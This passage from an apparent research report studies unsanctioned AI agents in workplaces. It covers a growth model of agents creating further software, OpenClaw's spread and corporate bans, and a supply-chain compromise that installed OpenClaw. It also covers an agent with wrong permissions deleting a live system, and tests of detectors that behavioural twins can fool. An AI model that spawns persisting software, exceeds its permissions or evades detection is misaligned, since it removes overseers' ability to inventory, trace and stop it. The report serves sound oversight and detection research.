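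Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. On shifts with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times higher than on shifts with five or fewer, after adjustment for factors such as the time of day and the type of ward. The difference in frequency was smaller than this ratio may suggest. In the unadjusted counts, nurses used a workaround in about 45 per cent of cases at the lower workload and 85 per cent at the higher one, a little under twice as often. Workarounds were also more likely in the evening than in the early morning. The study did not detect fewer workarounds among nurses with more than two years' experience than among newer ones.

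This doesn't prove that a heavy workload causes workarounds. Two of the hospitals averaged six or seven patients per nurse and the other two averaged four or five, but each hospital also used different software. A clumsy scanning system at one of the busier hospitals could account for part of the difference in workarounds.

The same group had already used these observations in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), which found that the odds of a medication error were about three times higher when the nurse had used a workaround. Most of the errors (78 per cent) were omissions, and 6 per cent were wrong doses. The skipped scan need not have caused the error, because a nurse in a hurry may skip a scan and miss a dose for the same reason. The students had instructions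 to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous mistake, but they never had to during the study.

A nurse on one of these wards would have saved time on almost every round by skipping a scan, and would very rarely have seen any harm result. She would therefore have learned little from experience about the risk she was taking.

### How exceptions become routine

Workarounds often begin as improvisations that take seconds or minutes. According to Alter, successful ones can become routine over days or weeks, and the organisation may eventually adopt them officially, but many remain workarounds. In one factory he describes, engineers set up a temporary manual procedure because a new grinding machine had early problems. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, and the factory never made full use of the machine. At a hospital, interns passed a list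 of workarounds on to their successors.

The best-known account of how bad workplace habits can lead to disaster comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Seals in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes how engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, analysed it each time and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return made it easier to accept similar damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

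Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had largely followed its procedures for reviewing risk, but had come to accept more damage as normal. This is in some ways more worrying than what people now mostly mean by her phrase "normalisation of deviance", which is that a group comes to treat repeated rule-breaking as normal because no disaster has followed.

In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational researcher, described a "practical drift" away from the written rules, in which each unit slowly adapted its procedures to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, had got used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters. This did no harm on ordinary days, when the two groups had little contact. On the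 day they met, each group acted as if the others were still following the original plan.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen looked for a pattern across several accidents, including the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described an organisation as working within three boundaries. If it crosses the first it goes bankrupt, if it crosses the second its staff are overloaded, and if it crosses the third it has an accident. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the third. Rasmussen predicts in the caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), that under strong pressures behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary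 of acceptable performance". People notice high costs and exhaustion every day, but they may not notice that they are close to an accident until one happens.

In 2006 the French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti and three colleagues adapted this picture to healthcare and divided it into three phases. At first, rules define a safe way of working. Then pressure for results leads staff and managers to work outside the rules, and this becomes normal practice. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, explain that Amalberti's group called this "normal illegal", because colleagues tolerate the violations and the job may even require them. In the last phase the violations grow more extreme, people stop noticing them, and patients may come to harm. Amalberti's group thought that violations could also stabilise or recede before then, and that organisations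 could manage them but not eliminate them.

Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook disagree about what has to change before an organisation is in danger. For Vaughan it is people's judgement of what is acceptable, so an audit that checks only whether they followed the rules would find little wrong. For Rasmussen, ordinary pressure to save money and effort is enough, even if nobody changes their mind. Snook locates the danger in the gaps between groups, and his account may be the most useful for thinking about agents. Suppose the insurer's claims team lets an agent write to brokers because it assumes the finance team checks the figures, while the finance team has quietly given the checking to an agent of its own. Each team's arrangement might be tolerable if the other still worked as the procedures describe.

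### Why managers let workarounds continue

Managers often know about workarounds and could stop them. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (Röder et al., 2014) uses 22 interviews about hospitals and retail supply chains to examine four workarounds. Doctors copied patient records onto USB sticks or emailed them out of the hospital, and staff shared a standard password intended for emergencies. In the supply chains, buyers placed orders using their own sales forecasts, and fashion companies collected product data in spreadsheets because the standard system lacked fields they needed. The organisations could have prevented all four by technical means. The hospital, for instance, could have disabled its USB ports.

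Röder's team found that managers were more willing to tolerate a workaround when they expected efficiency gains, and less willing when it exposed the organisation to legal or financial trouble. The hospital benefited when doctors took records home, because they got more done. One interviewee said that if the ports were closed and a senior physician had to write his papers at work, he would say, "Then I won't see my family at all." The same hospital hid the identities of famous patients in its system, because a leak about one of them would have hurt the hospital far more. An ordinary patient's records are just as private, which suggests that the managers gave more weight to the danger to the hospital than to the harm to the patient.

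Weaknesses in the official system also let managers deny responsibility. If a workaround was discovered, they could blame the software for being slow or for failing to prevent it. Röder's team call the system a "scapegoat". Differences in power also mattered. An interviewee at the hospital saw the risk in the chief of medicine using a USB port, but said he had no authority to stop it.

The study is small and relies heavily on people other than the managers whose decisions it explains. The hospital interviewees were eight physicians, a security officer and an IT director, and seven of the twelve people in the supply chain group were consultants. The study is better evidence that such tolerance exists, and of the reasons people give for it, than of how common it is.

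Alter describes a case closer to shadow AI. An international hotel chain limited email attachments to a few megabytes and blocked social networks, which made it hard for marketing staff to reach customers. One marketing manager personally paid for a private network connection and used it from home. The manager's immediate boss and the head of the hotel were responsible for applying head office's rules locally, but they had good reasons not to and tacitly supported the workaround.

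Managers may also change their minds about a workaround later. A related case study, *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (Röder, Wiesche and Schermann, 2014), found that people regard a workaround as a process improvement if its benefits outweigh the risks, and as a control failure if someone has misjudged the risks and the violation comes to light. Managers could therefore call the insurance analyst to a disciplinary hearing for the same behaviour they had praised as initiative a month earlier.

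### What Australian managers said about AI

Senior people at Australian infrastructure operators gave Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reasons that fit this older research well. Interviewees said that staff used unapproved AI mainly to save time on writing and summarising. Another reason was poor internal systems, including some databases from the 1980s. When the approved tools couldn't handle their data, staff looked for their own solution.

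The companies were slow to provide official alternatives. Some plan in five-year cycles, which one interviewee said made them too slow to take advantage of an emerging technology. Another pointed out that an approved tool costs the company money. Public tools cost employees little or nothing, and as one participant said, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone." In Alter's terms, employees faced a large obstacle and already had a workaround available.

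Several interviewees said senior leaders' enthusiasm for AI made staff feel free to experiment, although the rules did not yet formally allow it. Staff received little training to correct that impression. Software suppliers added to the confusion by switching on AI features in products the company had already approved, so employees could start using unassessed AI without installing anything.

Some organisations tolerated unapproved tools as a stopgap. One participant said they would probably block them after providing an official version, and another planned to end people's own subscriptions when Microsoft's Copilot arrived. These plans may be sensible, but Alter's factory also had a temporary procedure. At least one interviewee had used unapproved AI to prepare a technical report, and a manager who has done that will find it awkward to discipline someone else for it.

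Senior people gave these explanations for their staff's behaviour. Employees might have given less flattering reasons, such as boredom or a wish to look more capable than they felt. Blaming pressure to be productive also suits both sides, because it makes the employee look diligent and the manager look understanding.

### How far the older research applies to AI

The hospital and hotel cases show that well-meaning people break technology rules under pressure and that their managers often let them. The same is probably true of AI, and the Australian interviews suggest that it is. But some unsanctioned AI use doesn't fit the theory of workarounds. An employee who turns on a new feature to "see what it does for two days", as one participant put it, isn't trying to get past an obstacle, and reducing her workload might give her more time to experiment.

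The idea of drift also assumes that people start from a safe procedure and move away from it. The Dutch hospitals had such a procedure, and it dealt with a known danger. But staff at several of the Australian companies had formed their AI habits before any policy existed. Their employers were trying to introduce a new rule to people with settled habits, which may be harder than keeping people to an old one.

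When a nurse skips the scan for a dose of medication, only that dose is affected, and skipping the next scan takes another decision. An analyst who sets up an unsanctioned AI agent to run every Monday decides only once, and the agent keeps running even when she is on holiday. The number of times employees break a rule is therefore a poor measure of how much unsanctioned activity follows.

The tool can also change while the employee's behaviour stays the same, whereas Rasmussen describes people moving towards a fixed boundary. One Australian interviewee complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". If an update lets the analyst's agent send files as well as read them, she is closer to an accident although she has done nothing new, and her months of safe experience were with a tool that could only read files.

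Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think normalisation has already begun at the companies they studied. Interviewees often cited the lack of visible harm as a reason to tolerate informal use or delay action, and the researchers argue that this makes minor breaches seem routine and weakens the response to early warnings. Vaughan described the same kind of reasoning. But the researchers interviewed each organisation only once, so they couldn't observe standards slipping over time, and managers who weren't worried because they had seen no harm may have been right.

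### Workarounds as repairs

Many researchers think that workarounds do more good than harm, or at least that organisations couldn't function without them. Procedures can't anticipate every situation, and some are badly designed. One company's software couldn't issue an order for a free item, so staff entered a price of five dollars whenever a supplier offered one. Refusing the goods would have helped nobody. Alter also cites a study in which eight of twelve high-performing managers described getting round policies that stood in their way. He objects to terms such as "shadow system" because they imply that a workaround is illegitimate before anyone has looked for its benefits.

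Stricter enforcement can make matters worse. In another of Alter's examples, a quality control group required other units to fill in forms about their project plans, and people sometimes entered invalid data to buy time. The researcher who studied the case concluded that tighter control might produce more false data. Similarly, an insurer that demands a monthly declaration of all AI use could end up with a register that looks complete but doesn't help it learn what its staff are running.

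In *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that workarounds enable patient care and can also compromise it. Most of the studies presented workarounds as a problem, but few measured their effects. The review also found that nurses' workarounds depended on group norms and on a wish to appear competent and help colleagues, which makes them hard to treat as individual misconduct. Churruca and colleagues worry about violations spreading through hospitals, but they describe everyday flexibility as mostly beneficial and reject a zero-tolerance approach.

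The argument that organisations learn from workarounds depends on managers finding out about them. When nurses devise a better way to record a dose and the hospital adopts it, the whole hospital benefits. But an employer learns nothing from an AI tool that an employee hides, and most AI users in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had hidden their use at some point. The employee's colleagues may still copy her set-up, along with its faults.

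### Theories built backwards from disasters

Vaughan and Snook each worked backwards from a disaster, and Rasmussen drew his pattern from a series of accidents. Anyone who investigates a disaster this way is likely to find that people had been bending rules or accepting warning signs for years. But someone who spent a month at an organisation with a good safety record might find much the same. The Dutch nurses, for example, departed from procedure in most of the cases the students watched, without anyone calling it a catastrophe.

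IBM's breach data have the same limitation, because they leave out organisations where nothing went wrong. The drift theories explain how an organisation could slide towards an accident without anyone intending it, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

Churruca and colleagues cite a study that tracked compliance with an anaesthesia safety policy over a year. Compliance declined, apparently beginning with senior staff, and the researchers didn't need a disaster to notice it. This supports the view that people follow rules less over time even in ordinary conditions, and that those with authority can set the example. The study doesn't show that compliance would have kept falling until a patient died.

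*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that also reproduced the drift Rasmussen predicted. The simulation assumes the pressures he described, so the result shows that his explanation is coherent and that those pressures could be enough to cause drift. Real organisations may also have pressures against drift, such as a cautious regulator or a nurse who insists on scanning everything.

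For the distributed route, the evidence is therefore much stronger for the first two conditions than for any prediction about where they lead. Employees break technology rules for ordinary reasons, and managers often have something to gain from letting them. Measuring how often tolerance of unsanctioned AI grows, settles down or reverses would require research that follows many companies over several years, including those where nothing goes wrong. The Australian interviews and the vendors' surveys can't show this, because each captured only a short period.

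## How unsanctioned agents spread and create more software

Workarounds usually spread because people copy each other, as the insurance analyst's four colleagues copied her set-up. AI agents spread this way too, but they can also write new software as they work, and some of it keeps running after the person who wanted it has forgotten about it. Canale and Soulis argue that agents will therefore make shadow IT grow faster than any earlier technology did, and exponentially under certain conditions. Their argument is relevant to the third condition of the distributed route, which is that staff move from chatbots to agents and the agents spread from one employee to another.

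### Three mechanisms

Agents make tools quick and easy to build. Employees used to get unapproved software by installing or subscribing to something others had made. Now the analyst can describe a small program that sorts claims forms by region, and her agent will write it within minutes. As evidence, Canale and Soulis cite more than 1.1 million public code repositories that use a developer kit for language models. They also cite trade press reports of a 2026 McKinsey survey, in which almost one in three respondents worked for an organisation that had turned down a software purchase because coding agents could produce the same thing in-house.

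This evidence is indirect. Programmers own most public repositories, and the companies in McKinsey's survey were making official decisions. Experiments on programmers' speed have also had conflicting results. In a randomised trial, experienced developers working on mature code took 19 per cent longer with AI, while in an earlier experiment developers using AI finished a well-defined task 55.8 per cent faster. Canale and Soulis reply that experts' speed matters little here, because an employee only needs a small tool that is good enough for her own use. They are probably right, because both experiments used much weaker AI than people had by late 2026, and the analyst can't program, so she would have built nothing without AI.

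Agents also act with their users' permissions, so they can add software to a computer without asking the IT department. In one afternoon, the analyst's agent might download a code package, start an MCP server to reach the claims database, write a script, and schedule it to run on her computer at six every morning, all without anyone's approval.

Finally, agents leave software behind, and some of it may itself be an agent. Canale and Soulis call the tool an employee adopts first-order shadow IT and the things it creates second-order. The six o'clock script is second-order, and so is an automation that passes each broker's email to a language model and carries out whatever action the model returns. Unlike the script, that automation meets the definition of an agent. Any scripts it writes are third-order, and the analyst may never learn that they exist. An MCP server can't create more software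 by itself, but it adds to what every agent that uses it can do.

If the IT department removes the analyst's original agent, the script still runs at six the next morning. A company that has deleted all the agents its staff installed may therefore still have a lot of unapproved software.

The evidence for this third mechanism is the weakest. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of tools that use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to other software. The share of use involving tools that change something, such as a file or a booking, rose from 27 to 65 per cent in little more than a year. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this shows agents acting more often, but not that the things agents make go on to make other things.

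### A model of the stock of unapproved software

Canale and Soulis combine the mechanisms in a simple model that counts an organisation's unapproved items month by month. For ordinary shadow IT, the count follows this equation:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + κ × A(t)

Next month's stock is whatever survives from this month plus whatever employees add. With agents, the equation becomes:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

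| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The month |
| S(t) | The stock of unapproved tools in month t, without agents |
| X(t) | The stock of unapproved items in month t, with agents |
| A(t) | The number of employees using unapproved tools or agents in month t |
| N | The total number of employees, which is the most A(t) can reach |
| δ (delta) | The share of the stock that disappears each month, because the organisation removes it or people abandon it |
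| κ (kappa) | New tools per user per month, without agents |
| ρ (rho) | New items per user per month, with agents |
| φ (phi) | The share of the stock that consists of agents |
| σ (sigma) | New items that each of those agents creates per month without a person's involvement |

Ordinary shadow IT levels off. Once everyone who will adopt unapproved tools has done so, employees add a constant number of tools each month, while the number that disappear rises with the total. If all N employees are users, each adds κ tools a month, and a fraction δ of existing tools disappears each month, the total settles at κN/δ.

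Agents change the equation in two places. Employees add items at the rate ρ, which Canale and Soulis expect to be much higher than κ, and the stock adds to itself at the rate σφ. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock still levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, the stock grows by a constant percentage every month and would keep growing even if employees stopped adding to it.

The threshold is an average of one successor per item. An item with a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each month lasts 20 months on average. If the average item produces one new item every ten months, it leaves two successors, and the stock grows. If the organisation triples the monthly removal rate to 15 per cent, the average item lasts under seven months and leaves two-thirds of a successor, so the stock shrinks. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more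 than one other.

### Working through the numbers

Canale and Soulis chose their numbers to illustrate possible outcomes and did not estimate them from data. Each agent user creates half an item per month (ρ = 0.5), and the share of employees who use agents rises towards 100 per cent, reaching 70 per cent after one year and 91 per cent after two. In the runaway case, 5 per cent of the stock disappears each month (δ = 0.05). When they raise δ to 0.15, the stock settles at 10 items per employee, compared with 1 for ordinary shadow IT.

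For 0.5/(0.15 − σφ) to equal 10, σφ must be 0.10. This would happen if, for example, one item in five were an agent and each agent created a new item every two months. At that value, the stock in the runaway case grows by 5 per cent a month through its own reproduction and doubles in about 14 months.

Growth is faster than that at first, because employees' additions are large compared with the small stock. The next table shows the results of running the equations forward from zero. The figures for ordinary shadow IT use assumed values of κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, which produce the level of 1 item per employee.

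| Time | Ordinary shadow IT | Agents, δ = 0.05 | Agents, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 items per employee | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 28.1 | 7.0 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 112 | 9.1 |
| Eventually | 1 | No limit | 10 |

The tenfold gap between 10 and 1 understates the effect of agents because the table gives ordinary shadow IT the lower removal rate. If a company removed 15 per cent of its ordinary unapproved tools each month, it would end up with a third of a tool per employee, and the gap would be thirtyfold.

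Most of this increase doesn't depend on agents reproducing. If σ is zero, so that agents never create anything without a person, and δ stays at 0.05, the stock still levels off at 0.5/0.05, or 10 items per employee. With these numbers, easier tool-building alone multiplies shadow IT by ten, though the stock can't grow without limit unless agents reproduce.

The assumption that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent is also generous. The surveys suggest that between a quarter and a half of knowledge workers have ever used AI of any kind against their employer's rules, and the managers interviewed at Australian utilities reported no unsanctioned agents at all. If only a quarter of employees took up agents, the level of 10 would fall to 2.5. The threshold would not change, because it doesn't depend on how many people use agents.

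An employer can influence all of these quantities. Canale and Soulis suggest that approved alternatives would reduce the number of users, while tighter permissions and lists of allowed MCP servers would reduce the rates at which people and agents create items. A policy on automations could lower the share of items that are agents. The employer can also raise δ by removing items, but has to find them first.

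### What nobody has measured

Canale and Soulis consider the first two mechanisms documented and the third plausible. They know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The case for exponential growth therefore depends on σ, whose value is unknown and could be close to zero.

σ would be hard to measure even with full access to a company's computers. Suppose the analyst tells her agent to "set up whatever you need" for the quarterly figures, and it creates six scripts and a scheduled task. She asked for the result but not for any particular item, so a researcher could count the seven items as hers, under ρ, or as the agent's, under σ. The best-known cases of agents producing agent software also began with a person's request. If researchers assigned to ρ every item that can be traced to a human request, σ might always be tiny.

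The model also treats φ, the share of agents in the whole stock, as fixed, but the share of agents among the items that agents create matters more. Suppose that one item in five is an agent because employees keep installing them, but only one in fifty of the items that agents create is an agent. If each agent creates half an item per month, it produces a new agent only once every 100 months, while 5 per cent of agents disappear every month. Agents then create far too few new agents to replace those that disappear, but multiplying σ by φ gives 0.10, twice the removal rate, which wrongly places the company above the threshold. Scripts that sort files or fill in spreadsheets are useful to far more people than automations that build other automations, so the share of agents among the items that agents create could well be low.

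Unlike scripts, agents also need a paid account with a model provider, unless they run on a local model. An employee who gets a surprising bill will look for the cause, so agents would disappear faster than other unsanctioned software. Falling prices would weaken this effect.

### Growth with a ceiling

Growth is exponential because the equation is linear, which means an agent creates new items at the same rate whether its company has ten unapproved items or 100,000. In the runaway case, a firm of 1,000 people has 112,000 items after five years, and it is hard to imagine uses for them all. Canale and Soulis accept that a real organisation would face limits on attention, computing budgets and the number of useful tasks.

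A standard way to add such a limit, used for animal populations, is to multiply the reproduction term by (1 − X/K), where K is the size of the stock at which agents stop creating anything new:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ) × X(t) + σφ × X(t) × (1 − X(t)/K) + ρ × A(t)

This version is only an illustration, and neither K nor σ has been measured. If employees add nothing, the stock levels off where reproduction equals removal. With σφ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, that happens when (1 − X/K) is one half, so the stock levels off at K/2. If K is 100 items per employee, that is 50 items per employee. If each employee also keeps adding half an item a month, the stock levels off at about 59.

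A ceiling lowers the long-run forecast but hardly changes the early years. At 5 items per employee, it reduces the rate of reproduction from 10 per cent a month to 9.5 per cent. A company that counted its unapproved software for a year or two could see rapid growth without being able to tell whether it would stop at 20 items per employee or at 200. Even if the number of items levels off, there might be far more than anyone can check.

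The number of items is also a poor guide to danger. A script that renames files counts as much as an agent that can pay invoices, even though the agent could empty an account if it were badly set up.

The distributed route may not depend much on unlimited growth inside a single company. It needs agents with real access in a great many organisations, but only a modest number in each. Whether this happens depends mainly on how many people adopt agents and what they allow the agents to do. In at least one well-documented case, people adopted an agent very quickly.

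### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw began in November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger spent a weekend building a program that connected WhatsApp to an AI model. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) reports that he built it using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One agent helped create the software for many others, but a person decided to build it, so it is an example of ρ in Canale and Soulis's terms.

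OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Users can choose among several companies' models or run one locally. They can also add "skills", which are plug-ins that other people have written and shared. Weidener and colleagues counted more than 5,700 of these by February 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox and calendar, and can run programs. An employee who follows the security team's usual advice and restricts that access gets a less useful assistant.

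OpenClaw has no central server between users and their agents, which appeals to people who worry about privacy. It also means that no company has a list of OpenClaw's users or can switch off all their agents.

Nobody knows how many people started using OpenClaw at work. Within weeks the project had more than 179,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but people can star a project just to bookmark it. Agent counts can be even more misleading. The 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to only about 17,000 people, according to security researchers whom Weidener's team cite. The security company SecurityScorecard found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, which is a better sign of real use. But this count leaves out every copy that was properly hidden, and it doesn't separate office computers from home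 ones.

### Company bans

*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that three South Korean internet companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told their staff not to use OpenClaw at work in February 2026, within three months of its first release. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and the company said it wanted to protect its information assets. An OECD entry also lists Meta among the companies with a ban, but it is a weaker source because an AI system wrote its summary.

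The Chinese restrictions in March went further. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several of the state bodies that received warnings were also told to report any existing installations to their superiors, for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that for some employees the ban extended to personal phones that used the company's network.

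In the model, a ban on new installations reduces the number of users, while an order to declare and remove existing copies raises δ, at least for a month or two. The Chinese order relied on people to declare their own copies. An employee who had connected OpenClaw to a bank's email would have had to weigh the awkwardness of admitting it against a fair chance that nobody would notice if they kept quiet.

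The bans show that security teams were worried, and the order to declare existing copies suggests that the authorities thought some staff had already installed the program. The bans don't show how many had, since a cautious company might ban a program before any of its employees installed it.

### Approved rivals and OpenClaw's position now

Companies that banned OpenClaw did not necessarily object to agents. Naver has deployed Claude Code across its whole engineering organisation, according to Anthropic, which sells it. Kakao restricted OpenClaw on its own network, but Digital Today reported that Kakao's platform for outside developers supports connections to it. A company can offer a service to OpenClaw's users without letting the program read the company's own files.

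Software companies saw a market in this demand. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described a rush of business products in March 2026. Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw safer and more reliable, and Perplexity and Snowflake announced agents for office work. In January, Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files. According to Axios, Cowork's success led more people to OpenClaw, so an approved product can also increase interest in an unapproved one.

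If employees switch to an approved agent, the number of unsanctioned deployments falls, but the danger from each agent may not fall as much. Axios reports that someone at Amazon Web Services gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

*OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google searches for OpenClaw had dropped well below their March peak by the end of August 2026. Searches measure curiosity better than use, since people who use a program every day have little reason to search for its name. Still, interest in real products can fade within months, whereas Canale and Soulis assume in their example that the number of users only rises.

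Franzen was reporting on a new version of OpenClaw for companies, with permissions based on a person's role, records of who did what, and sessions that several colleagues can share. He judged that OpenClaw now had most of the security features its critics wanted, though not necessarily switched on by default. Shared sessions could increase or reduce the amount of forgotten software. They let more people see what an agent is doing, but the agent can also keep running after the employee who started it leaves, whereas some old tools used to disappear when their users left.

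In September the project announced another edition for organisations with sensitive data. Its developers had started the work at OpenAI, and OpenAI and the software company Red Hat were testing it internally. In the announcement, *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote that companies' deployment of agents that run continuously "remains limited", and that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin had a reason to stress the bans, because the new edition was meant to overcome them. But he also had a reason to present OpenClaw as widely used, so his admission that it wasn't is more believable.

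Lin was summarising what organisations had told the project. An analyst who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop against her employer's rules doesn't send feedback to its developers, and neither does her employer if it doesn't know. His account is good evidence that official use was low in September 2026, but it provides little evidence about unofficial use. A ban by default also makes every copy at those organisations unsanctioned, including some that a more relaxed employer would have approved.

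### Agents that nobody chose to install

OpenClaw has also reached computers whose users did not choose to install it. Early in 2026, an attacker tampered with an official release of Cline, an AI coding assistant. For the next eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received OpenClaw, with full access to their system. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before the package was withdrawn, and Krebs on Security put the number of affected systems in the thousands.

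The number of working agents was probably smaller. Some people may have downloaded the package more than once, and an installed copy of OpenClaw can't do anything until it has access to a model. Neither account reports what the copies did.

The two equations leave out this kind of spread because they count only items that an organisation's own employees and agents create. An employer that had trained its staff perfectly and approved Cline after a careful review would still have had an unapproved agent on its programmers' computers by the end of that day. Withdrawing the package stopped new installations, but somebody still had to find and delete the existing copies one by one.

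## How organisations lose sight of their AI and how they can regain oversight

The fourth condition of the distributed route is that organisations fail to detect unsanctioned agents or fail to stop those they detect. When an agent is unsanctioned, an organisation may lack all five things it needs to oversee an AI system: an inventory that includes the system, a person responsible for it, a record of its actions, a way to stop it, and enough evidence to reconstruct events when something goes wrong.

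### One wrong figure at the insurer

One of the insurance analyst's colleagues has allowed an AI agent to reply to brokers on its own. Suppose it sends a broker an email from the team that puts a client's outstanding claims at £40,000 instead of £400,000. The broker negotiates the client's next policy on that basis, and somebody notices the mistake six weeks later.

The investigator starts with the firm's software inventory, which doesn't list the agent. Inventories are good at finding installed products but often miss tools that employees have put together themselves. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on a Windows computer, looking for six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, its behaviour while running, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history. Claude Code, a commercial product, left all six. A home-made agent left two: a connection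 to an AI service and the commands it ran.

The investigator then looks for whoever is in charge of the agent. Nobody approved it, so nobody is responsible for checking its output. The colleague installed it, the analyst designed the set-up he copied, and their manager liked the faster replies. If the colleague has since left the firm, perhaps nobody there knows how his version worked.

The mail server has a copy of the email under the colleague's name, but that record doesn't show whether he or the agent wrote it, or how many other messages the agent sent. The firm may have to treat everything he sent to brokers over several months as suspect.

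The IT department can stop the agent by disabling the colleague's account, but then he can't work either, because the agent has no login of its own. The analyst and her other colleagues still have their agents, and any script that an agent has scheduled will keep running.

Finally, to find out why the figure was wrong, the investigator needs the spreadsheet the agent read, the instructions it had at the time and the version of the model that produced the answer. Running the agent again may not help, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who interviewed managers at Australian infrastructure operators, list this variability as an obstacle to investigations. One of their interviewees complained that suppliers offer "no transparency of what model it is at any time".

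Approved agents can have some of these problems too, if a company sets them up carelessly. But each part of oversight takes work in advance, such as adding an entry to a register or switching on a log. The approval process gives somebody a chance to do that work, whereas with an unsanctioned agent it happens only if the employee thinks of it.

### Looking compliant without being able to prove it

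The threat model that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues drew from their interviews describes ordinary staff and trusted suppliers, who have legitimate access and mean no harm, whereas threat models normally describe attackers and how they might get in. The model's central idea is the assurance boundary, which contains all the systems, procedures and technical controls that keep an organisation's data and decisions open to inspection. AI use can cross this boundary in three ways.

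Data leaves the company when an engineer pastes a report into a public chatbot. The company may know that the engineer visited the site, but it usually doesn't know why, or what they did with the answer.

Approved software can also gain capabilities that nobody has assessed when a supplier adds an AI feature in a routine update or employees find a new use for a tool they already have. One interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals what a colleague earns without breaking any access rule. Access rules control which files a person can open but were not designed for a tool that can read all those files at once and work out what they imply together.

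Third, organisations can lose observability when technically skilled staff install tools, run their own models or connect AI to internal documents without a review. Such systems may keep no logs, and they can bypass the rule that people should have only the access they need.

The researchers call the combined effect assurance erosion. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme. A water company could file the required documents on time while its engineers drafted parts of a maintenance procedure with a chatbot that none of the documents mention. An auditor reading the files would find them in order, but if the procedure later turned out to be wrong, the company might be unable to show where the text came from or who had checked it.

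This is a useful description of a problem that ordinary incident counts would miss, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers inferred some of the risks from gaps in companies' controls, not from reported events. Only one interviewee explicitly described chatbots as a way for insiders to take data out. The word "erosion" also implies that companies could once prove what their paperwork said, but nobody measured whether they could. One interviewee called shadow AI a new variant of companies' long-standing problem with shadow IT.

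The threat model also covers only people who type questions and read the answers, not autonomous agents. An unsanctioned agent would fit the third pathway and probably make it worse, since nobody reads each answer before the agent acts on it. The interviews can't confirm this, because none of the managers had seen such an agent.

### Telling an agent from ordinary software

An agent on an office computer keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands. So do many programs that have nothing to do with AI, such as one that downloads software and installs it. Canale and Soulis put the difficulty in formal terms. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

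x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave the same way but differ in identity. Behaviour includes the other programs a program starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity means the names of the software and of the services it connects to. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same result, so if one is an AI agent and the other is not, it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the other program.

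Canale and Soulis admit that this is logically trivial. Its importance depends on how much ordinary software resembles an agent, so they built a test. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which stayed connected to a real AI service and repeatedly ran a harmless command. The agents used invalid passwords, so they sent no data and no model replied. The test also included three AI components that are not agents, such as an MCP server running alone.

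They also ran nine harmless workloads for comparison. Three used the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to services unrelated to AI, such as a public library of Python software. Five were routine programming jobs, and the last had fooled an earlier version of their own detector. They ran all the agents and workloads five times on one workstation with an ordinary user's rights and compared four detection methods. In the table, a detection counts if the method made it in most of the five runs.

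| Method | Agents detected, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 | AI components flagged, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, limited to software that runs scripts | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any software | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

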